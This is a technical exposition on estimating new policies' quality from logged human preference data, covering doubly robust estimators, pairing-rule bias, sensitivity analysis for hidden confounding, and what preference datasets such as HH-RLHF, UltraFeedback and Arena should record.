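If the old policy's probabilities are unknown, the analyst can train a model to imitate the logged actions and use the model's probabilities instead. For control data with few states, *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the simplest version, which divides the number of times an action appears in a state by the number of visits to that state. If a state never appears, the method gives every action the same probability. The error scales with the number of states divided by the number of samples, so counting doesn't help with camera images, which rarely repeat.

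For text, Xu and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to predict each token of the logged responses from the prompt and the tokens before it.

The training data must include the rejected responses. If the analyst imitated only the winners, as in the substitute reference policy of Rafailov and colleagues, the imitation in the example above would produce A 62.5% of the time, and the weights would be 1.28 and about 0.53. The estimate would then be $\tfrac12(0.625\times1.28+0.375\times0.53)=0.5$. With a perfect imitation of the winners, the formula gives 50% for every new policy whose responses all appear among the winners, because the weighting exactly cancels the information from the labels.

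One imitation model can stand in for several generating policies, but only if its inputs let it distinguish their histories. The robot log described earlier merges a policy that always turns left twice with one that always turns right twice. If the recorded state does not show the first turn, an imitation model learns to choose left or right with equal probability at each step. It gives two lefts a probability of 25%, although they make up half the log, so their weight is twice as large as it should be. A language model avoids this because each prediction depends on all the earlier tokens. With enough data and capacity, it can reproduce the combined output of any number of models without labels showing which model produced each response.

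Small errors still compound over a long response. If an imitation gives each token 99% of its true probability, the weight of a 300-token response will be about 20 times too large.

### Adding a preference model as a second chance

The *direct method* is an alternative to weighting. The analyst fits a preference model $\hat g$ to the labels, generates responses from the new policy, and uses $\hat g$ to predict how they would compare with the logged ones. This needs no propensities, but any error in $\hat g$ carries over into the estimate.

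Xu and colleagues combine the two methods. For each logged pair they compute

$$\underbrace{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(X,y,Y)+\hat g(X,y,Y')\big]}_{\text{direct method}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\big[\hat w(X,Y)-\hat w(X,Y')\big]\big[L-\hat g(X,Y,Y')\big]}_{\text{correction}}$$

and average the results. In the correction, $L-\hat g$ is the preference model's error on a pair that someone actually labelled. The weights determine how much that error matters for the new policy. If the new policy favours the first response, an underestimate of that response raises the final answer. If it favours both responses equally, the error has no effect.

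The estimator is *doubly robust*: it converges to the truth if either the preference model $\hat g$ or the estimated reference policy is correct. If $\hat g$ is correct, its errors average zero on every pair, so the correction also averages zero, even with wrong weights, and leaves the direct method's already correct estimate unchanged on average. If the weights are correct, the correction cancels the direct method's error on average.

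The example with A and B shows the second case. Let $\hat g$ always predict 50%, so the direct method gives 0.5. Half of the pairs contain both A and B, and on those A's win rate is 25 percentage points higher than $\hat g$ predicts. The weights differ by 1.2, so the correction is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times1.2\times0.25=0.075$, which brings the total back to 0.575.

When both models are somewhat wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. If each is off by a tenth, the bias is on the order of a hundredth, so the method can help in practice, where neither model is exactly right.

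### How well the estimates work

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on generated film reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of annotators. They knew the true reference policy and the true preferences, so they could replace either with a bad substitute. The substitute was random numbers for the preference model and a language model without fine-tuning for the reference policy. The table converts their mean squared errors for a 7-billion-parameter model into typical errors in percentage points.

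| Correct components | 500 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Preference model only | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| Reference policy only | 15.8 | 12.9 |
| Neither | 51.5 | 21.4 |

One correct component helps, but the errors are still large compared with the true preference rate, which in a version with a smaller model was 68.1%, only 18 points above an even contest. With only the reference policy correct, the error stopped shrinking at about 13 points from 2,000 pairs onwards, although the theory predicts that it should go to zero. One likely reason is that the weights were capped at 100, which keeps a few responses from dominating but introduces a bias that more data cannot remove.

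They also trained policies to maximise the doubly robust estimate, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and called this doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO). On summaries of Reddit posts, with a GPT-4o model as judge and a reference model deliberately chosen to be a poor match for the data, DRPO won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of DPO. On HH-RLHF, the version with a Bradley-Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons against PPO, a standard algorithm for training on a fitted reward, and performed about as well as DPO.

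These win rates are weak evidence that the weighting worked as derived. During training, the researchers kept every weight between 0.04 and 2.5. If a response makes up 1% of the log and the new policy gives it half the time, its weight should be 50, but the cap limits it to 2.5. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the preference model and from comparing freshly generated responses, which DPO does not do.

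### A different question from the same logs

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) also estimates the quality of a new policy from old rankings, but it scores the policy on whether it puts the best of its own responses first. The policy generates a list of different responses, and its score is the probability that annotators would rank the first one highest. With a list of two, a policy scores 50% if its responses are equally good, whether both are excellent or both are terrible. The score therefore cannot be used to tell whether the new policy is better than the old one.

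The weights also differ, because Xu and colleagues replace one response in each pair and keep the logged opponent, while Bhargava and colleagues have to reweight the whole list, so the ratios for its members multiply. To make the ratios less extreme, Bhargava and colleagues weight unordered sets instead of ordered lists. They can do this because annotators' rankings depend only on which responses are in the list, not on the order in which the policy produced them. If the list contains every possible response, all policies produce the same set and every weight is 1.

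In simulations with seven possible responses, the set-based doubly robust estimator was the most accurate when the reward model was correct. As the reward model became less accurate, the direct method fell behind the weighted estimators. A second experiment used 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven responses from popular language models. It treated Phi-3 as the old policy, although other models had written the responses, and used Phi-3's known probabilities as propensities. Because these probabilities were known, the experiment didn't test how well a missing policy can be recovered.

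### Why the pairing rule matters as well

Xu and colleagues assume in all their results that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from the same policy, though they acknowledge that real responses may come from several models. A perfect estimate of the models' combined output would solve this problem if responses were paired at random, but many datasets use other pairing rules.

Suppose half the responses in a log come from a strong model and half from a weak one, and their outputs never overlap. The strong model's response beats the weak model's 90% of the time. An analyst wants to know how often the strong model would beat a random response from the log. Half of its opponents would be its own responses, which it beats 50% of the time, and half would be the weak model's, so the answer is $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.9=0.7$.

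The imitation model correctly learns that each strong response is half as likely in the pool as under the strong model alone. Strong responses therefore have a weight of 2 and weak ones a weight of 0. Half the average weight of the winners is then simply the share of pairs that a strong response wins, and this depends on the pairing rule:

| Pairing rule | Pairs won by a strong response | Weighted estimate | Truth |
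|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses from the same model | 50% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Two independent draws from the pool | 70% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| One response from each model | 90% | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The pool of responses is identical in all three rows, so improving the imitation model cannot help. In the last row, 0.9 is the correct rate at which the strong model beats the weak one, but that is not the quantity being estimated. The error in the derivation is writing the probability of a pair as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$. When each pair contains one response from each model, the probability of a strong–strong pair is zero, not the quarter this formula gives.

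A common check on weights also fails to detect the problem. If the estimated reference policy is right and gives some probability to every response the new policy can produce, the weights of all logged responses should average 1, and here they do under every pairing rule.

A correct estimate of the pooled policy is no longer enough to make the doubly robust estimator correct, so it now needs a correct preference model. With a correct preference model, it still gives 0.7, because the direct method compares strong responses with the whole pool. With a preference model that always predicts 50%, the correction adds 0.4 to the direct method's 0.5, and the estimate is again 0.9.

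A general solution is to weight whole pairs. If $q(y,y'\mid x)$ is the propensity of a pair for a given prompt and $\mu$ is the policy that should supply the opponents, the weight becomes

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\mu(y'\mid x)}{q(y,y'\mid x)}.$$

The denominator contains both the policy mix and the pairing rule. When the log has only strong–weak pairs, this weight is undefined for strong–strong pairs, so the analyst needs another argument. In this example the analyst can use symmetry, because any model wins half its contests against itself. For a new policy that wrote different strong responses, the analyst would have to rely on a reward model.

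Recognising the sources can help even if their probabilities remain unknown. An analyst who knows which model wrote each response can count how often each pair of models appears. The counts will contain some errors. A classifier with 95% accuracy on each response and independent mistakes would make 9.5% of strong–weak pairs look as if they came from a single model. The classifier also can't show whether the choice of pair depended on the responses themselves. In UltraFeedback, the ratings determine both the pairs and the labels, so a table of model names would leave out the most important part of the rule for choosing pairs.

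### An unknown opponent and hidden information

When the reference policy is unknown, the quantity being estimated is unclear. In the strong and weak example with independent draws, the strong model beats the pool 70% of the time. If 10% of the pool came from the weak model, the strong model would win 54% of the time, and if 90% did, it would win 86%, even though the strong model itself is unchanged. Estimates from different datasets are therefore comparable only if their pools are alike. The analyst can choose a known policy as $\mu$ instead, but must then reweight both responses, which makes extreme weights more common.

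Extreme weights usually mean that the log contains little evidence about what the new policy does. Xu and colleagues assume that the ratio between the new and old policies never exceeds some constant. Capping the weights enforces a limit in the calculation, but it largely discounts the responses on which the two policies differ most.

None of these methods removes hidden confounding. In the earlier driving log, unrecorded weather raised the preference for fast driving from 55% to 76%. Every pair of a fast and a slow drive gets the same weight, so weighting leaves the 76% unchanged. A preference model fitted to these labels also predicts 76%, so its errors average zero and the correction term is zero. The estimate is therefore still 21 points too high, even though the weights and the preference model both describe the log accurately.

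## How strong hidden confounding must be to reverse a preference

An analyst who suspects a hidden confounder, such as the unrecorded weather in the driving log, can use a *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong the confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. The analysis identifies which preferences a weak confounder could overturn and which only a very strong one could, but it cannot show whether a confounder exists.

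### Two ways to limit a hidden variable

The usual measure of confounding strength is how far a hidden variable shifts the odds of treatment. Here the treatment is a pair entering the log. In the driving example, a pair enters the log with probability 0.8 on dry roads and 0.2 on wet ones, so the odds are 4 and 1/4. If the weather is unknown, the probability is 0.5 and the odds are 1.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's model compares two values of the hidden variable, $u$ and $u'$, for cases with the same recorded information $x$:

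$$\frac{\text{odds}(x,u)}{\text{odds}(x,u')} \le \Gamma.$$

Zhiqiang Tan's *marginal sensitivity model* compares the odds for each value with the odds given the recorded information alone:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{\text{odds}(x,u)}{\text{odds}(x)} \le \Lambda.$$

In both Rosenbaum's model and Tan's, a parameter of 1 means no hidden confounding, but the same confounding can have a different value in each. The driving example has $\Gamma = 16$ in Rosenbaum's model and $\Lambda = 4$ in Tan's. If Rosenbaum's parameter is at most $\Gamma$, then Tan's is also at most $\Gamma$. If Tan's is at most $\Lambda$, then Rosenbaum's is at most $\Lambda^2$. Several papers write $\Gamma$ for Tan's parameter, so readers also need to check each paper's definition.

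Tan (2023), in *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies*, uses Bayes' rule to rewrite the odds ratio as a ratio between the distributions of potential outcomes among untreated and treated cases. For preferences, this compares the labels people would have given when the pair was not logged with the labels they gave when it was.

### A bound for one comparison

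The bound below is a new, unpublished derivation for preference labels. The closest published work is *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017), which bounds an average when the probabilities of entering the sample are unknown.

Let $f(u)$ be the probability that annotators prefer the first trajectory when the hidden variable equals $u$. Define the weight

$$w(u) = \frac{P(u)}{P(u \mid \text{logged})},$$

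which is above 1 for conditions that are rarer in the log than in the population. Assume that every weight lies between $1/L$ and $L$. The observed preference is $p = \sum_u P(u \mid \text{logged})\, f(u)$, and the true one is

$$p^* = \sum_u P(u \mid \text{logged})\, w(u)\, f(u).$$

No term in the second sum can be less than $1/L$ times or more than $L$ times the matching term in the first, so $p^*$ lies between $p/L$ and $Lp$. The same argument applies to the share who prefer the second trajectory, so $1-p^*$ lies between $(1-p)/L$ and $L(1-p)$. Together these give

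$$\max\!\big(p/L,\; 1-L(1-p)\big) \;\le\; p^* \;\le\; \min\!\big(Lp,\; 1-(1-p)/L\big).$$

For $p = 0.7$ and $L = 1.5$, the true preference is between 0.55 and 0.80, which corresponds to a reward difference between 0.20 and 1.39. The majority can reverse once the lower limit falls to one half, which happens at

$$L = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

| Observed preference | True preference if $L = 1.5$ | Reward difference if $L = 1.5$ | $L$ at which the majority can reverse |
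|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 37% to 70% | −0.55 to 0.85 | 1.11 |
| 60% | 40% to 73% | −0.41 to 1.01 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 55% to 80% | 0.20 to 1.39 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 70% to 87% | 0.85 to 1.87 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 85% to 93% | 1.73 to 2.64 | 5.00 |

Without further assumptions, nobody can narrow these intervals. A hidden variable that completely determined each label could produce either end.

In the driving example, dry roads make up 50% of the population and 80% of the log, and wet roads make up the rest of each. The weights are 0.625 for dry roads and 2.5 for wet roads, so $L$ is 2.5. With $p = 0.76$, the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.90. The true value, 0.55, is well inside it because weather influences the labels but does not determine them. The majority for fast driving could reverse at $L = 2.08$, so an analyst who allowed for 2.5 could not say which speed annotators prefer on average.

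Some decisions require more than a majority preference. For example, with the earlier fuel cost of 0.5, driving fast is the better choice only if the true preference for it exceeds $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%. The lower limit reaches 62% at $L = 1.57$, so hidden confounding could make driving fast the worse choice well before it could reverse the majority.

Knowing the pair's propensity narrows the interval. If the pair enters the log with probability $\pi$ and $\lambda$ is Tan's ratio, the weight is $\pi + (1-\pi)\lambda$. With $\pi = 0.5$ and $\Lambda = 4$, the weights lie between 0.625 and 2.5, and the true preference lies between 0.475 and 0.85. In *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tighten their intervals similarly, using population facts such as survey response rates. Knowing the propensity rarely helps with text, because the propensity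 of an exact pair of responses is almost zero, which makes $L$ and $\Lambda$ practically equal.

The formula also treats $p$ as known. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer the first trajectory, a 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from about 61% to 79%. Using 61% lowers the reversal point from 1.67 to 1.28. For estimators that weight by propensities, *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) accounts for sampling error by recomputing the bounds on resampled data.

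Uncertainty accumulates when an analyst chains comparisons. In the earlier example, A beat B 73% of the time and B beat C 73% of the time, which put A ahead of C by 2. With $L = 1.5$, each step could be anywhere from 0.39 to 1.52, so A's lead over C could be anywhere from 0.78 to 3.04. This assumes the Bradley-Terry model holds for the population's average preferences.

### Confounding at every step

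A trajectory results from many actions, and a hidden variable may influence all of them. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) extends Rosenbaum's model to this case. It estimates the reward a new policy would earn, using logs that record rewards rather than preferences.

They show the difficulty with an example in which a hidden coin toss decides whether the outcome is good, and the agent's actions have no effect at all. Suppose the agent chooses a certain action at each step with probability 55% if the coin landed heads (the good outcome) and 45% if it landed tails. This is a mild bias, with $\Gamma = 1.5$ at each step. Among trajectories in which the agent chose that action every time, the odds of a good outcome are $\Gamma^{T/2}$ after $T$ steps:

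| Steps | Good outcomes in the log | True rate | $L$ for the whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 88% | 50% | 4.3 |
| 20 | 98% | 50% | 29 |

An analyst who trusted this log would conclude that always choosing the action leads to success.

Language models take one action per token, so bounds on hidden confounding at each token quickly become useless. An unrecorded developer instruction that shifts each token's probability by 1% compounds, like the imitation errors described earlier, to a factor of about 20 over 300 tokens. At that factor ($L = 20$), only majorities above 97.5% are safe from reversal. For a pair of such responses, the factor could reach about 390. It is better to treat the pair as a single treatment and bound the instruction's effect on the whole pair, although the analyst must then justify that bound directly.

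Namkoong and colleagues similarly assume that hidden information affects only one decision, at a known time. In their simulation of sepsis treatment, doctors decide at a patient's arrival whether to give antibiotics, based partly on unrecorded conditions. Later decisions depend only on recorded measurements. The unrecorded conditions move the probability of giving antibiotics between 31% and 69%, so $\Gamma$ is 5.

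Namkoong and colleagues compared a policy that gives antibiotics at the start with one that does not. They calculated the *design sensitivity*, here the value of $\Gamma$ at which the bounds for the two policies cross. A simple bound, which multiplies every outcome by the least favourable factor, had a design sensitivity of 1.75. Their own bound, which also requires the weights to average 1, had a design sensitivity of 5.6. Only their bound could support the correct choice, antibiotics, at the true level of confounding.

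In a single comparison, the preferences for the two trajectories must add up to 100%. This requirement raises the $L$ needed to reverse a 70% majority from 1.4 to 1.67. Without it, multiplying by the worst factor gives only the limit $p/L$, which reaches 50% at $L = 1.4$.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with no fixed end. In these tasks, a product of weights over time could grow without limit, so they compare how often the old and new policies visit each state instead. In a small test, the old policy chose an action 25% of the time under one hidden condition and 75% under the other, which corresponds to $\Lambda = 3$. Their bounds contained the true value when they set $\Lambda$ to 3.

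This works only if past actions do not influence the hidden variable. Kallus and Zhou warn that without this restriction, the bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative". Tan derives the narrowest possible bounds for several periods without this restriction, and finds that requiring the limit to hold for intermediate states as well as the final outcome does not narrow them at all.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, offer a partial check on whether hidden variables persist. If earlier states help predict the next state even when the analyst knows the current state and action, their method is unsuitable, and they recommend collecting better measurements. Preference data would often be a difficult case because a developer's instruction lasts for a whole response and an annotator's aims can last for hundreds of comparisons.

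### Narrower bounds and steadier estimates

Recent work on single decisions has improved both the bounds and the methods for estimating them. In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) call a bound *sharp* if no narrower bound is valid under the same assumptions, and an estimator *efficient* if it has the lowest variance among unbiased estimators.

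An earlier method by Kallus and Zhou searched for the worst hidden confounder separately for each candidate policy. The search was unstable because it divided outcomes by estimated propensities, and its bounds were wider than necessary. Hess and colleagues replace the search with a formula.

For a rare treatment, the worst case under Tan's model gives the worst $1/(1+\Lambda)$ of the logged outcomes a weight of $\Lambda$ and the rest a weight of $1/\Lambda$. With $\Lambda = 1.5$, the worst 40% have a weight of 1.5 and the other 60% have a weight of two thirds. If 70% of labels favour the first trajectory, the worst 40% consist of the 30% that are unfavourable and another 10% that are favourable. The favourable labels then have a total weight of $0.1 \times 1.5 + 0.6 \times 0.667 = 0.55$, the same lower limit as before. The rule also works for graded outcomes, such as scores from 0 to 5.

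Allowing for confounding can change which policy looks best. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) choose the policy with the best worst-case result or the best worst-case improvement. In data on a US job-training programme, the standard method's policy was to train nearly everyone. Their policies became more selective as they allowed for stronger confounding, and favoured people with more education but low previous earnings. In data on Head Start, a preschool programme for low-income families, the standard method's policy was to enrol no children, while theirs prioritised children from poorer families whose mothers had less education.

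For preference data, sharp bounds would keep an analyst from abandoning a conclusion that no confounder of the stated strength could reverse. Efficient estimation would reduce the sampling error in the interval's endpoints. Neither shrinks the interval, so a 70% preference with $L = 1.5$ still gives an interval of 0.55 to 0.80, even with a million labels.

### Choosing $L$

Analysts cannot determine the right value of $L$ from the data, so they need another basis for choosing it. One approach is to compare the hidden variable with recorded ones. Jin and colleagues leave out each recorded variable in turn and measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change. Bruns-Smith and Zhou defend this kind of comparison with the example of lung cancer, where an unrecorded variable is unlikely to matter more than smoking.

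The argument is much weaker when the most important variables are missing. Suppose the driving log records the time of day, and night driving is 50% of all driving but 40% of the logged pairs, which gives a factor of 1.25. An analyst who assumed that the unrecorded weather mattered no more than this would put the true preference between 70% and 81%, when it is actually 55%. Recorded variables also differ greatly from one another, as age and an orthopaedic diagnosis did in the intensive-care data that Pace and colleagues studied.

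A randomised subset gives a better benchmark. Jin and colleagues used the random assignment of eligibility for job training to calculate separate bounds on its effect. They then chose the smallest $\Lambda$ at which the lower bound from the sensitivity analysis no longer exceeded the lower bound from randomisation. For preferences, an analyst could show some pairs in randomly chosen conditions. If fast driving won 55% of those comparisons and 76% of the logged ones, the smallest $L$ that could explain the difference would be $0.45/0.24$, or about 1.9. That is below the true 2.5, because a hidden variable that completely determined the labels could produce the same gap with a smaller imbalance.

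Comparing data from known policies can give a minimum for $L$. In the earlier example with two differently cautious policies, fast driving won 76% of one policy's pairs and 62% of the other's. If annotators judged both by the same standard, both results must be compatible with one true preference. The two intervals first overlap at

$$L = \sqrt{0.38/0.24} \approx 1.26,$$

so $L$ must be at least 1.26, though here it is really 2.5. Agreement between policies would not show that $L$ is small, since they might all react to the weather in the same way.

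Jun and Zincenko (2026) argue in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* that limits on odds ratios are hard to interpret, so they limit the number of hidden types of people instead. In a job-training dataset, their method allowed two, three or four types, and assuming two gave much more precise conclusions than assuming three or four. But they infer the types from the shape of the earnings distribution, which a single yes-or-no label lacks, so the method does not carry over directly to preferences.

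An analyst who cannot justify a particular $L$ can report the value at which the decision would change. Readers who know how the company collected the data can then judge whether confounding that strong is plausible. A published value from another field is a poor substitute. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports a study of sepsis records that used $\Lambda$ between 1.4 and 2.5, but an analyst can infer little from doctors' decisions about how a company paired chatbot responses.

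### Use in preference learning

No published work appears to apply Rosenbaum's or Tan's model to preference-based reward learning. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use a similar method in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They consider all the rewards that fit the feedback and choose the option with the best worst-case performance. Their rewards are uncertain because the feedback is not informative enough, not because of hidden confounding. Their method could be combined with either sensitivity model by keeping every reward whose differences fall within the sensitivity bounds for all the compared pairs.

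Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment, in which some users focus on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, gives some idea of how large $L$ could be. Suppose the analyst wants the average preference of an equal mix of the two groups, but the log omits users' aims. If a share $\rho$ of the users who judged a prompt had the matching aim, then $L = 0.5/(1-\rho)$. This is 1.7 at $\rho = 0.7$ and 5 at $\rho = 0.9$, where only majorities above 90% would be safe from reversal. At $\rho = 1$, as in the original dataset, there is no overlap, so no finite $L$ is large enough.

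## What future preference datasets should record

The people who collect a preference dataset usually know most of what later analysts have to guess. They can record a model's name and temperature with almost no effort when the model writes a response, but this information may be impossible to recover years later.

### What existing datasets contain

OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) is one of the older text datasets and has one of the better records. It contains 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. A sample row in its documentation gives coded names for the worker and for the policy that generated each summary, along with the batch and the worker's confidence. The accompanying paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), explains the policy codes. For example, a name beginning "sup4_ppo_rm3" refers to the fourth supervised model after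 further training against the third reward model.

The paper also reports the number of labels for each pair of policies, although the researchers admit they had no systematic plan for choosing the policies. The counts for the final reward model total 64,709 comparisons. About 41% of these, or roughly 27,000, compare two outputs from the same policy, so an analyst could use them to avoid the correlations that come from mixing strong and weak policies. Another 44% include a human-written summary. All 20 policies were compared with human-written summaries, which gives the analyst a common baseline.

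The record for Anthropic's HH-RLHF is much coarser. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three groups of comparisons:

| Source of most responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The project's first model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The first model with rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
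| A succession of models trained with RLHF | 22,000 | None |

Rejection sampling here means generating several candidates, usually 16, and using a reward model to choose among them. About 95% of the harmlessness comparisons come from the first model without this step, and none come from the RLHF-trained models. The pool of workers also changed during the project. If results differ between groups, an analyst can't easily tell whether the models, the question or the workers caused the difference.

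Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) randomised part of the data collection for *UltraFeedback*. For each of 63,967 prompts, they drew four different models from a pool of 17 and gave each a randomly chosen principle to follow. Hugging Face's preview of a copy of the dataset shows the four model names beside each prompt. If every set of four was equally likely, any two models both answered about 4.4% of the prompts, or roughly 2,800. An analyst then knows the propensity of each combination of models, unless someone has selected pairs by their ratings. Because the four models always differ, *UltraFeedback* has no pairs of responses from the same model.

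The model-comparison website LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 public votes, each with the two models' names, the conversation, a session ID and the vote's position in the session. After each vote, the site reveals the names and draws two new models. If one response won, both new models receive it as context. All the Gemini models did worse on later votes, and two of them declined less when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. Without the position and the earlier conversation, an analyst could mistake these patterns for a change in users' tastes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that different pairs of models in this dataset almost never answer the same prompt.

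Datasets from 2026 record more of what AI agents do. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces Arena Webdev Preferences, a set of 6,858 comparisons between websites built by agents. The set includes each agent's full sequence of actions and the rules for excluding comparisons. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 24,000 paired conversations with models that search the web, whose answers depend partly on the search results.

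| Dataset | Policy behind each response | Settings and instructions | Pairing and filtering | Labeller | What the labeller saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Type of model, by group | Number of candidates, usually 16, for one group | Same or different models; weakest preferences dropped | Description of the pool | Two replies in the worker's own conversation |
| OpenAI summaries | Coded name, explained in the paper | Temperature for some policies | Counts for each pair of policies | Coded ID | The summaries, then the post |
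| UltraFeedback | Model name | Random principle in the system prompt | Four models drawn from 17 | GPT-4 | All four responses together |
| Arena 140K | Model name, sometimes with a date | Not among the key fields | New models after each vote | Session ID | Both responses, with names hidden until the vote |
| Arena Webdev Preferences | Full sequence of actions | Instructions from the user | Filters stated | Arena users | Two working websites |
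| Uni-RLHF | No field | No field | Platform offers several rules | Crowdworkers | Two segments |

None of these datasets provides the probabilities of the logged responses. Model names also don't always identify a specific version. "o4-mini-2025-04-16" refers to one release, but "chatgpt-4o-latest" refers to whichever version OpenAI was serving at the time.

### A minimum record

The invented row below shows the minimum a collector should save with each comparison, in addition to the prompt, the responses and the label.

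| Field | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and checkpoints | P-07 at step 12,000; P-03 at step 8,000 | Finding same-policy pairs and gaps between policies |
| Other inputs | System prompt S-2; web search on; results saved | Comparing responses written under the same conditions |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7; top-p 0.95; one sample each | Telling rare responses from impossible ones |
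| Pairing rule | Two independent draws from six equally likely policies | Calculating the propensity of each policy pair |
| Filters | Ties kept; 212 of 10,000 pairs discarded as unreadable | Limiting how far the discarded pairs could change a result |
| Labeller and assignment | L-118, chosen at random | Separating disagreement between people from noise |
| Display | Prompt and full responses; P-07 on the left; no names | Checking that the log contains what the labeller saw |
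| Date | 3 November 2026 | Detecting changes in labellers' standards |

An agent's policy includes more than a language model. Arena's 2026 ranking treats agents as systems of several components, and a change in any component could change the agent's behaviour. A log should therefore record the version of each tool and of the software connecting it to the model. For a robot, the log should record sensor readings and any commands from a human operator.

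A dataset that records its pairing rule should also record the candidates the rule could choose from. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses active learning to select the comparisons expected to be most useful, with responses from 30 models. After DPO training with one selection method, the average benchmark score rose by 0.112 when the method could choose from all 30 models, by 0.073 with only the 15 smallest, and by 0.017 with only the 15 largest. Recording only the method's name would not distinguish these three cases. The restricted pools differed from the full pool in number of models as well as model size, so the results don't isolate the effect of size.

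Datasets should record how many pairs were discarded, because a reasonable-looking filter can change the outcome. Arena Webdev Preferences excludes comparisons in which the user spent less than one minute or more than ten minutes on the websites. Suppose 100 people compare sites A and B. Forty notice that B is poor and choose A in less than a minute. The other 60 take between one and ten minutes and split evenly. A wins 70% of all the comparisons but only 50% of those that remain after filtering.

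An analyst can calculate a range for A's true share only if the collector reports how many comparisons the filter removed. If it removed 40 and A won 30 of the remaining 60, A might have won anywhere from none to all of the missing 40, so its true share is between 30% and 70%. The public version of Arena Webdev Preferences has 6,390 of the 6,858 comparisons. If one kind of website won 60% of the public comparisons, it won between 56% and 63% of the full set.

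Labellers can see unintended clues about which model wrote a response. Workers for HH-RLHF told Bai and colleagues that the rejection-sampling models responded more slowly. A worker could have learned to recognise these models without seeing their names. Recording the delay would let an analyst check whether it affected the labels. Showing both responses only when the slower one is ready would remove the clue.

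Recording dates helps because labellers' expectations change. Bai and colleagues found smaller differences between models than in an earlier experiment. They mainly attributed this to a change in sampling, but also suggested that workers may have become used to better models. A reader can't tell from the date alone which explanation is right, so the collector also needs to save the sampling settings.

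### A full record

A fuller record adds information that is harder to collect or more sensitive:

| Field | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Totals of −148.3 and −171.9, plus a value for each token | Weighting the data to evaluate a new policy |
| Pair propensity | 1/36 for this ordered pair of policies | Correcting for how often policies met |
| Labeller's instructions and experience | Guidelines version 3; 240 earlier comparisons | Comparing labels from different periods |
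| Strength and time taken | Slight preference; 41 seconds | Studying close decisions |
| Reason | "The second answer ignores my budget" | Finding features that people care about |

The log-probabilities have to describe the procedure that actually produced the response. If the software changes the temperature or removes unlikely tokens, the collector should save the probabilities after those changes. Rejection sampling needs a further correction. Suppose a model gives the best possible response 1% of the time, and the software generates 16 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scorer recognises the best response, the chance of showing it is

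$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 15\%.$$

Using the model's own probability of 1% would give this response a weight about 15 times too large. The dataset therefore needs to record the number of candidates and the version of the reward model that chose among them. Saving the rejected candidates and their scores would make the correction easier to check.

The other responses shown with a response may also affect its score. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score four responses together on separate criteria, and also had it score each response alone for overall quality. On a test set of human preferences about web-based answers, a reward model trained partly on the criterion scores had 65.2% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for one trained on the overall scores. On three other test sets, the two models differed by at most one percentage point. The researchers suggested that either the separate criteria or the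 chance to compare responses could explain the difference. An analyst who later reduces four responses to one pair should therefore keep a record of the other two.

Labeller codes are most useful when each person contributes several labels. *ResponseRank* set out to compare each labeller's choices with one another, using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons that records preference strength and time spent. When training on a small part of the data, it kept each labeller's comparisons together, because random sampling could have left only one or two per person.

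### Why random assignment is better than a record

Analysts can adjust for the variables a dataset records, but random assignment also protects against variables that nobody thought to record. In the earlier driving example, showing the pair in randomly chosen weather would have given roughly the correct average even if the log omitted the weather.

Random assignment makes the hidden variable $U$ independent of the pair $T$, so $P(U \mid T) = P(U)$. Adjustment instead requires $U$ itself, or a good substitute, and enough examples of each pair at every value of $U$.

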